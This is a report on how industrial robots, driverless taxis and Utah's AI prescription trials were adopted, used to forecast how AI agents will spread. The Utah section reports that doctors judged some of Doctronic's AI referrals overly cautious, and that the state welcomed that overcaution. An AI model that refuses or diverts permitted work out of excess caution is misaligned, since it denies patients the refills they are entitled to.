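Experts in the Michigan survey said that American buyers wanted robots to pay for themselves within two or three years. The single installation would therefore have to save about $42,000 to $62,500 a year. Engelberger, who had every reason to encourage sales, thought it uneconomic to run fewer than three robots at one site because of the maintenance they needed. Three robots could cost $300,000 to $400,000 installed, and Hunt and Hunt expected small firms not to buy them because of that cost.

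Small firms had already been slow to take up numerically controlled machine tools. In a 1978 survey of firms with 50 to 100 employees that were likely candidates for the tools but did not use them, more than 72% had not evaluated them. By 1983, nearly thirty years after the tools went on sale, they made up only 4.7% of the machine tools in American use, according to *Programmable Automation Industries* (1984), a chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Yet half of the major firms that could use them had begun to do so within about five years. These last two figures are consistent because the 4.7% is a share of all machines, including decades-old ones in small workshops, while the other figure counts large firms that had bought at least one.

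### Japan and the United States

The five-year figure comes from the economist Edwin Mansfield, who also measured how quickly firms adopted robots. His 1988 paper, *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, used data from 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones. In the United States, half of an industry's major potential users had robots an average of 12 years after the industry first used them, with a range of one to 20 years across ten industries. The Japanese average was eight years. Mansfield's 1961 study of older innovations had found an average of 7.8 years, so American firms were slow to adopt robots even by the standards of heavy industry.

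Mansfield attributed Japan's faster adoption of robots entirely to its later start, since Japanese firms could learn from earlier users in the United States and elsewhere. If the same holds for AI agents, a hospital that waits could adopt one faster than the early adopters did, provided they publish what went wrong.

The countries differed much more in how many robots each firm used. In 1985 Japanese firms had four to eight times as many per 10,000 employees as American firms in the same industry. Japanese managers often invested in robots that returned 20% a year, while American managers frequently insisted on 30% or more. Mansfield estimated from the Japanese firms' data that their use of robots would have fallen by at least half if they had required the same return as the Americans. So equally capable firms can buy very different numbers of the same machine because they require different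 returns.

Wages are another explanation. The Associated Press reported that robots caught on faster in Japan and Germany because labour there was scarcer and more expensive, and the Commerce Department agreed that American factories had plenty of workers who cost less than robots. Tani's figures support this only partly. Among seven other industrial countries, wages accounted for about 81% of the variation in robot use in 1984. Including the United States lowered the share to 19%, because American wages were the highest of all when converted at that year's exchange rates. The dollar was unusually strong in 1984, which may explain the misfit, but a general rule that holds only without the United States has weak support.

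Tani, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, also estimated how far other countries trailed Japan. The number of robots per factory worker was growing by about 47% a year in each of the six largest economies studied, so Tani treated them as following the same curve at different dates. The other five were 4.4 to 7.8 years behind Japan according to the paper's summary, or 4.3 to 7.5 years according to its detailed results, in which the United States was the closest.

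Tani suggested using these lags to predict robot use, and the American lag can be tested. Japan had 7.5 robots for every 1,000 factory workers in 1985. If American factories had stayed 4.3 years behind Japan, they would have had about 145,000 robots by early 1990, roughly four times the actual number. The 37,000 robots they had in 1991 equaled about 1.9 per 1,000 workers, a level Japan had reached in about 1981, so the lag had grown to around ten years. A lag measured while robot use is growing at the same rate in every country does not predict what happens once growth slows in one of them.

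### Five million robots and a changing denominator

The world had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500. Forecasters in the 1980s were right that robots would become common, but wrong about when and in which country the boom would happen.

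Government policy was part of the reason. The federation's president credits China's modernisation to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Even in China, three groups of industries (electronics, cars, and metal and machinery) took 72% of new robots in 2025.

Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is the usual way to compare countries of different sizes. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the annual report of the International Federation of Robotics, lists China's density as 567, ahead of Germany's 449 and Japan's 446. In 2026 the federation reportedly revised China's figure to 166. That would be below the averages for Western Europe (267) and North America (204) in the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026).

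The two densities differ because they count different groups as manufacturing workers, not because the number of robots changed. China had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, by Müller's figures. A density of 567 robots per 10,000 workers implies about 36 million factory workers, and a density of 166 implies about 122 million.

The choice also changes how steep the curve is. In Assembly's *Robot Density in U.S. Sets New Record* (2019), the federation's president gave China a density of 97. From there, density rises almost sixfold in a few years if the later figure is 567, but by about 70% if it is 166. Neither increase is reliable unless the federation counted workers the same way for both figures.

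Robot counts also depend on how robots are defined. Japan's trade association used to include hand-operated manipulators and machines that could follow only one fixed sequence, and Tani removed these before comparing countries. The American association adopted a narrower definition in 1979 and had to reduce its count.

These problems will be worse for AI agents because, unlike robots on a factory floor, they can't be physically counted. The same bank could truthfully report either that agents make 60% of its decisions on small loans or that they make 5% of all its lending decisions.

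### What applies to software agents

Hunt and Hunt distinguish product technology, which people buy for its own sake, from process technology, which firms use to make something else. They cite several studies in which new products spread faster than new processes. Smartphones are product technology. Industrial robots are process technology, and so is an AI agent that approves loans, even if it runs on the same model as a popular chatbot.

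Software avoids most of what made robots expensive. In both car-industry installations, the robots and other physical items made up about three quarters of the cost. An agent that runs on a bank's existing computers would need none of them. With only design, controls, programming, training and lost output to pay for, the single installation would cost $35,000 and would pay for itself within two or three years by saving about $12,000 to $17,500 a year. Many small firms that could never have justified buying a robot could justify that cost. Kellogg Insight's *The Robots Are Not Coming* reports that American spending on information technology took off about ten years after the technology was introduced, while investment in robots stayed close to its early level.

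The remaining quarter would probably be larger for a high-stakes agent, because it includes checking that the system works. Hunt and Hunt note that a robot could not detect whether it had done its job correctly, so factories had to set up separate checks. A badly welded car door is easier to find than a loan refused for a bad reason or a dose that is slightly too high.

Firms that use agents will also have to redesign the work around them, as factories had to for robots. Companies usually tried their first robots in a part of the factory that could run separately from the rest. This made early success more likely, but there were few such places. Using more robots meant rethinking the whole plant, which the economist Bela Gold argued was discouraged by the American preference for quick returns. A hospital could do well with an agent that books follow-up appointments and still learn little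 about how to reorganise a ward around agents that treat patients. Agents should have more places to start than those robots did, because they handle untidy information far better than the robots handled a misplaced part.

Forecasts of AI agent adoption can repeat the 1980s mistake if they add up buyers' stated plans. Firms' six-month expectations for AI have been accurate so far, but carmakers' eight-year plans for robots were not. The risk is greatest where a few customers dominate the market, as General Motors did for robots. OpenAI and Anthropic also get most of their business revenue from a small share of firms, so if a few of those firms changed their minds, adoption of AI agents could shift as sharply as adoption of robots did in 1986.

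## Driverless cars

A driverless taxi resembles an AI agent in a high-stakes role more closely than an industrial robot does. Its software makes the driving decisions with nobody at the wheel, a mistake can kill someone, and the company that runs it needs government permission. Driverless cars also have a long record of forecasts that are old enough to check.

### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

California passed a law in 2012 that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver aboard, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Over the next seven years, several companies and their leaders predicted when driverless cars would arrive.

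| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A driverless car in commercial ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 without opening a driverless service |
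| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production starting, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars and half a million trips a week in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first driverless rides came in 2025 |

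Brin came closest but was still off by about three years. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo now reportedly hopes to have 20,000 cars about five years later than it first planned.

Regulators don't seem to have caused most of these misses. General Motors postponed its 2019 launch because Cruise needed more testing. California had rules for cars without drivers from April 2018, and by November Waymo had a permit to test them there (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). Arizona regulates driverless cars more lightly than California, yet in May 2023, more than two years after opening in Phoenix, Waymo was giving only about 10,000 rides a week. Driverless cars didn't spread faster because they were not good enough or cheap enough to run.

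Most companies that tested driverless cars in California never put them into public service. At the peak, 58 companies held state permits to test with a driver, and by June 2026 that had fallen to 36. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three a permit to put driverless cars into public service. The California Assembly describes Waymo as the only company that still holds a public-service permit. Someone who predicted in 2016 that driverless taxis would eventually work was right, but would probably have been wrong to predict that any particular one of these companies would succeed.

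### Waymo's growth since 2023

Once Waymo's cars worked, its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. That is a growth rate r of about 1.7, more than three times HDTV's 0.48, though ChatGPT's early growth was faster. eWeek thought Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the rate continued.

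According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Waymo's official count of weekly rides was more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Rides had taken 11 months to double, which lowers the growth rate r to about 0.75 a year. Waymo hasn't announced a higher number since. FutureSearch thinks the true figure is now between 550,000 and 700,000, and calls Waymo's target of a million a week by the end of 2026 highly improbable.

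California publishes better data than Waymo does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, which gives an r of about 0.4. Over the third quarter as a whole, rides fell 3% while miles driven rose 18%, and the share of miles with no passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that empty cars were preparing new areas. Either way, miles driven now overstate the growth in passengers.

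Waymo's fleet had 4,488 cars in November, judging by recall filings. A year earlier Waymo served five cities, according to CBS News. Current counts vary from 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 (Stumpf). Most of the cars are still in the oldest markets. Herger, citing Bloomberg, lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, roughly two thirds of the fleet, while some newer cities have only dozens.

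By late November, Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000, including miles driven without passengers. Medical AI software also grew fast but had a tiny share.

Other American operators are much smaller than Waymo. Stumpf says Tesla isn't close to Waymo's scale, and Amazon's Zoox has opened in Las Vegas. China's operators include Baidu and Pony.ai. Pony.ai used to test in California but has since moved its operations.

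### How Waymo enters a new city

Waymo starts by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. It was about to begin this work in Germany in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Next it removes the specialist and carries its own employees, then people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Dallas the last two stages were about six months apart, and Waymo says nearly 150,000 people from the waiting list rode in that time.

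Before each launch, Waymo also reviews its own safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. It must have insurance ready too, and has recruited Allianz Partners to handle insurance and claims ahead of its launches in London and Munich.

California also requires a sequence of permits. Under rules approved in April 2026, an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before its maker can apply to offer a public service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about an hour and a half, so the rule mainly delays newcomers.

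The company then needs approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers. The dates below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the Commission | Commission's approval | Days at the Commission |
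| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Earlier | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Larger parts of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

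Approval didn't get steadily faster with experience. The fourth application took almost as long as the first, partly because staff asked in May for more information about children riding alone and about major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had also objected, arguing that cities should have a say and citing Waymo cars that stopped in the road during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. The Commission's staff rejected the objection because the Commission had already settled that question at state level.

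Waymo began opening San Diego to the public about two and a half weeks after this approval, so by then it was waiting for permission, not for its software to be ready. The approval covered 18 counties at once. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo announced that much new territory within a single week in October. If every city had held a veto, the same expansion could have taken years. Each hospital does hold something like a veto, because it decides for itself whether to use an AI agent.

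### Cruise in 2023

In August 2023 the Commission let Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, run its paid service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed excessive, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then began to pull the car over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

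Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed a video that ended at the first stop. Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned that from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It said the main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

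The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit on the suspension, told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and let it test with a safety driver. Mathews (2024) reported that General Motors executives said for more than a year that Cruise would soon be back. But in December 2024 the company stopped funding the robotaxis. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) cites the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition, and gives expected savings of more than $1 billion a year.

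General Motors had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. The $500,000 fine reported in ABC7's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) was trivial by comparison. Losing permission to operate delayed Cruise, and GM, which was already spending heavily, decided not to fund the extra time. Cruise might have survived the crash if it had shown officials the whole video, though nobody can know.

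The DMV suspended only Waymo's competitor, and Waymo kept growing. In 2026, by contrast, the US aviation regulator withdrew single-pilot permission from careful and careless operators alike. An AI agent's failure in one hospital therefore need not close the market to other agents, provided the regulator can tell them apart.

### Partial bans

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV milder penalties than suspension. It can now shrink a company's fleet, limit the area, road types or hours of service, or require a person in the car. On 11 November it used these powers to bar Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

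Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, describes what led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once that year because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 cars and resumed freeway rides in late July. After the November order, it paused freeway rides in every market but kept operating on ordinary streets.

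The earlier pause, from May to July, affected the adoption curve. Hubbard estimates that weekly rides in California in July and August were about 9% below June's, then rose 24% in September. A forecaster who fitted a curve in August would have thought the market was saturated.

Partial bans should make it less likely that one accident ends a company, but they will probably also make regulators quicker to act. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend all of Waymo's service or ask it to leave the freeways voluntarily. A partial ban on an agent in a hospital could stop it from treating children while letting it continue to treat adults.

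### How safe the cars are

Waymo's researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers in a series of papers. The first, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 7.1 million miles without a driver. According to eWeek, a later peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo now publishes regular updates using the same methods. The latest covers 271.3 million miles in five areas up to June 2026 and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury.

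Over that distance, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo was in roughly 180 crashes that injured somebody, whoever was at fault, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

The human figures come from police records, and the researchers weighted them towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That adjustment is debatable, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The adjustment doesn't apply to serious injuries.

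The comparison has important limits. Waymo's cars travel on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the comparison excludes freeways. It also counts deaths together with serious injuries, because deaths are too rare to compare separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo's staff did most of the research, but the crash reports go to federal regulators and anyone can download the data.

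The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" seven weeks after Waymo published the 95% figure. Both can be right, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anybody doesn't count as a crash. Agencies that license AI agents are likely to behave the same way, so an agent could be safer than doctors on average and still lose permission to operate over a conspicuous failure in an unusual situation.

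The cars also still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the work grew with the fleet. A hospital that budgeted for an unsupervised agent would be assuming something Waymo hasn't achieved.

### Driver assistance and Litman's objection

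When General Motors left the robotaxi business, it turned to Super Cruise, which steers the car while the driver keeps watching the road. The company sells it in more than 20 models, and by December 2024 customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it. Because a person is still driving, General Motors doesn't need permission to run a driverless service in each new place. Carmakers can also improve such systems by updating the software in cars they have already sold.

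Although Waymo needed permits, it drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the second quarter of 2026, more than Super Cruise did in 2024. Super Cruise's mileage has presumably grown since then, but it is an assistive technology that spreads only as people buy cars, which most people don't do very often.

Safety features that manufacturers build into new cars spread slowly because owners take years to replace their old cars. Fly-by-wire spread slowly through aircraft fleets for the same reason. Suppose owners replace one car in 16 every year and every new car has the feature. After ten years, about 48% of the cars on the road would have it (1 − (15/16)^10). In practice manufacturers usually start with their expensive models, so it takes longer.

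The transport researcher Todd Litman has long argued against forecasts that treat cars like phones. Cars cost far more than phones, last much longer and face stricter rules, because a fault can kill people who never chose to buy one. In the early 2020s he expected most of the wider benefits of driverless cars, such as less congestion, to arrive only once the cars were common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s.

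Litman's objection applies less to robotaxis, because passengers don't buy the car. Each Waymo drives about 70,000 miles a year, several times as far as a typical private car, so a modest fleet can carry a lot of people. But doing 10% of American driving would require more than four million such cars, around a thousand times as many as Waymo has.

### A missed decade, then fast growth

Driverless cars were delayed for a long time and then spread quickly, so they support opposite forecasts for AI agents. The delay was mostly development time, and an agent that impresses people in demonstrations but still fails in unusual cases, as the cars of 2016 did, could face a similar one. For an agent that has already proved reliable in real use, the fast growth since 2023 is the better comparison.

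The growth rate varied even in those years. For Waymo to go from one mile in 10,000 to one in ten, its mileage would have to grow a thousandfold. That would take about four years at the 2023 to 2025 rate (r = 1.7), about nine at the following year's rate, and 17 at the growth rate of California's rides in the year to September 2026. These rates give dates from about 2031 to about 2043, assuming growth doesn't slow any further. Litman's dates look too pessimistic if the first rate returns and about right if the last one continues.

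A company could in principle add a million copies of an AI agent far more easily than Waymo can add 16,000 vehicles. But Waymo's passengers pay for their own rides, while an agent that treated patients would usually also need an insurer to pay, as the eye-screening software did.

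## AI agents in medicine, law, finance and public services

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether to renew patients' prescriptions. The state is trying to reduce doctors' role in stages, much as California let Waymo remove drivers from its cars. Utah publishes its agreements with AI companies, so the public can fairly easily see what the system may do and how well it has done. Many doctors and lawyers have begun using AI for their own work without any such agreement.

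### Utah's prescription trial

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Utah has made exceptions to its own laws through a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets officials set a rule aside for one company for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency that regulates the profession must sign the agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

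ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI system refills a prescription. The patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about their prescriptions and medical history. The system then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for the company. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

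Doctronic's system must go through three phases to gain independence. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals directly and the company checks 10% of cases afterwards. In the third, the company checks random samples. Seven months after the trial began, it was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The best-known example of AI prescribing had therefore so far been assistive use, with a doctor making every final decision.

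According to the state's published results for the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
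| Pass to a doctor | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually agreed with the system's decision. That left about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor found appropriate. But the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so this step could only improve the system's measured performance. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

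About three months into the trial, the office's status report on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the trial was helping patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of patient benefit for later phases.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement between the system and its reviewers doesn't prove the system is safe on its own. One reason is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system never asked about a new symptom, the doctor checking its work could miss the symptom too.

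The trial is also too small to show that the system is safe. Originally, the system could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. The state now requires 250 for each group of drugs, as well as its own approval. Even if none of the 250 renewals in a group harmed anyone, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high for a routine refill, so the safety of the second phase will depend mainly on which drugs are on the list and how quickly the company spots mistakes.

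In the second phase, doctors would still review about 350 of every 1,000 requests if the system kept referring 28% to them and the company checked a tenth of the rest. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the state described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

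### Ordinary refills as the standard

In a 20 April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

Critics also objected that the system can't access a patient's full medical record. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure or a new diagnosis of kidney disease, any of which could mean that a drug the patient already takes is no longer safe.

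In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. Many ordinary refills don't meet the stricter standard either. In busy practices, a covering doctor often approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's authorisation. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might have excluded many of them.

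The memorandum acknowledges the weak point in this comparison, which is that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and an emergency doctor examines them, while a chatbot does neither. Doctronic's patients also have long-term illnesses, for which past records matter most.

Utah's system was much easier to justify when compared with how refills are actually handled than with a careful doctor who has every record. European aviation researchers chose the harder comparison when they asked whether one pilot could be as safe as two, and the single-pilot proposal has stalled. Utah's choice of comparison probably helped its trial start so soon after the legislature created the office in May 2024.

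The objections changed the trial. The state removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every refill and a required doctor's visit after about 90 days. Safeguards like these make the system safer but give some of the work back to doctors.

### Who signs, who pays and what the FDA thinks

In Utah's trial of Doctronic's software, a licensed doctor is the named prescriber for every refill and either approves it personally or sets the protocol that the system follows. Utah hasn't given the software itself a medical licence. Once the second phase begins, one doctor could be the named prescriber for thousands of renewals they never saw. This lets the state keep its rule that a doctor prescribes while removing most of the doctor's involvement.

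Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. According to its FAQ, agreements now bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Companies must also carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes, or set aside their own money.

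Doctronic claims to have a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). If so, at least one insurer will cover an AI prescriber while others consider excluding AI claims, though Doctronic's AI handles only a short list of fairly safe drugs. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

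Utah can waive only its own rules, and the FDA regulates software that makes medical decisions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the news agency whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. As of November 2025 the FDA hadn't approved any device that used a large language model, so Utah's trial seems to be going ahead because the agency tolerates it. This lets a company start sooner than if it waited for approval, but the FDA can withdraw its tolerance more easily than an approval. American pilots found this year that the aviation regulator could end even a formal 40-year-old exemption.

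Other states could copy Utah quickly. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services. But because each state decides separately, AI agents would spread more slowly and less evenly than a phone app, much as Waymo has had to enter one city at a time.

### The first new prescriptions

Utah has since gone beyond refills. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a trial in which AI diagnoses mild or moderate acne and prescribes a cream or gel. The system sorts patients using photographs of the face and structured medical information, then chooses from preapproved treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or has severe acne.

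ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage of 100 patients, in which a doctor approves every prescription, and a second stage of 500, in which the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. The state's FAQ instead describes two doctors approving each prescription in the first stage and weekly reviews in the second. Either way, the trial will be very small for months. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

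Utah has also authorised prescription refills by Legion Health (for psychiatric drugs) and August AI, and a system from Expect Fitness that designs pelvic floor exercises. August AI and Expect Fitness had not started by early October.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law lets software prescribe. Prescribing acne cream is a low-risk way to test these questions, but a court ruling against the system could affect every other prescribing trial.

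Utah went from allowing AI to refill prescriptions to allowing it to prescribe in about eight months, which is very fast for medicine. But how quickly AI gets permission is a poor guide to how quickly its use will spread. The state starts with the safest conditions because mistakes there are easiest to undo, and it requires stronger evidence as the risk rises, so the early trials may be the quickest.

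### Doctors and lawyers who don't wait for permission

Doctronic needed a waiver, a list of approved drugs and insurance before its system could renew prescriptions, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about the same prescriptions with only a phone. Nobody could have brought a sedation machine into a hospital or a fly-by-wire system into a cockpit without approval. This difference is the strongest reason to think that AI will enter high-stakes work faster than those technologies did.

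There is some evidence that AI is entering high-stakes work. Some workers in Epoch AI's poll used AI that their employer hadn't provided, and a large majority of personal financial advisers use AI at work. But neither figure measures how often AI affects a high-stakes decision.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and public health and welfare to examine what professionals do once AI is available to them. It separates an organisation's purchase of an AI tool from a professional's choice to use it regularly, and both from reliance, which is how often the professional replaces their own judgement with the AI's. A professional can use a chatbot informally without the organisation buying it, but the AI takes over decisions only when the professional relies on it.

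Four things influenced whether people used AI: their own experience, their opinion of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others, such as patients or clients. The professions differed most clearly in using AI to search documents. Journalists, lawyers and public health staff often did this, but the medical participants reported that doctors seldom used AI to search patients' histories.

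Part of the reason was how easily people could spot a mistake. One public health worker pointed out that if an AI writes a bad spreadsheet formula, the formula doesn't work. But a medical history summary that leaves out an allergy looks just like a good one. Doctors also worried about lawsuits, and one didn't want an AI's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away".

Liability can't be the whole explanation, though, because lawyers can also face serious consequences for missing a document, and those interviewed still found these tools useful. Some AI companies offer to compensate law firms for a chatbot's mistakes, but the lawyer remains responsible to the client. Lawyers may be more willing than doctors to use the tools because the savings are large and easy to see, while doctors already have well-tested tools such as standard risk scores.

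A lawyer explained that the problem with using AI in court is that the defence can cross-examine an expert who thinks a defendant will reoffend, but can do little to challenge a score from software. The lawyer also thought judges might avoid AI because a bad decision could hurt them at the next election.

The study is small and probably over-represents people interested in AI. Only 16 of the 58 people contacted took part, two of them from law, and the researchers found some candidates through articles they had published about AI. Models have also improved a lot since the interviews. Participants in every field said that people became more positive as they used AI more, and one described clinicians trying out a secure chatbot their hospital had just launched.

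Note-taking software gives doctors a more immediate reason to use AI. It listens to a consultation and drafts the record for the doctor to check. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, report that doctors often spend one to two hours on records for every hour with patients, and that early evaluations found 20% to 30% reductions in documentation time. That would save 12 to 36 minutes for each hour of patient care. Most clinical AI still has no billing code, but a hospital can benefit from saved time even if no insurer pays for the software.

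All of this is assistive use, and there are limits to how far it can develop into autonomous use. A chatbot on a doctor's phone can't send a prescription or bill an insurer, and a doctor with limited working hours has to check its output. If AI cut the time a doctor needs per refill from three minutes to one, the doctor could handle three times as many, but handling ten times as many would mean leaving most of them unchecked.

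A tired doctor who signs every AI draft without reading it has handed the decision to the AI, but regulators and insurers would not notice and surveys would not record it. If doctors' signatures become a formality, AI could be making a large share of medical decisions well before any official adoption curve starts to rise. The queue-based refills in Utah's memorandum suggest that some signatures are already close to a formality, even without AI.

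Informal use could also make formal approval easier. Utah justified its trial partly by pointing out how little checking ordinary refills get. If doctors come to depend on AI drafts, a regulator that compares an AI agent with ordinary practice will find less difference between them and have less reason to require a doctor. This wouldn't apply to a regulator that asked for proof of safety instead.

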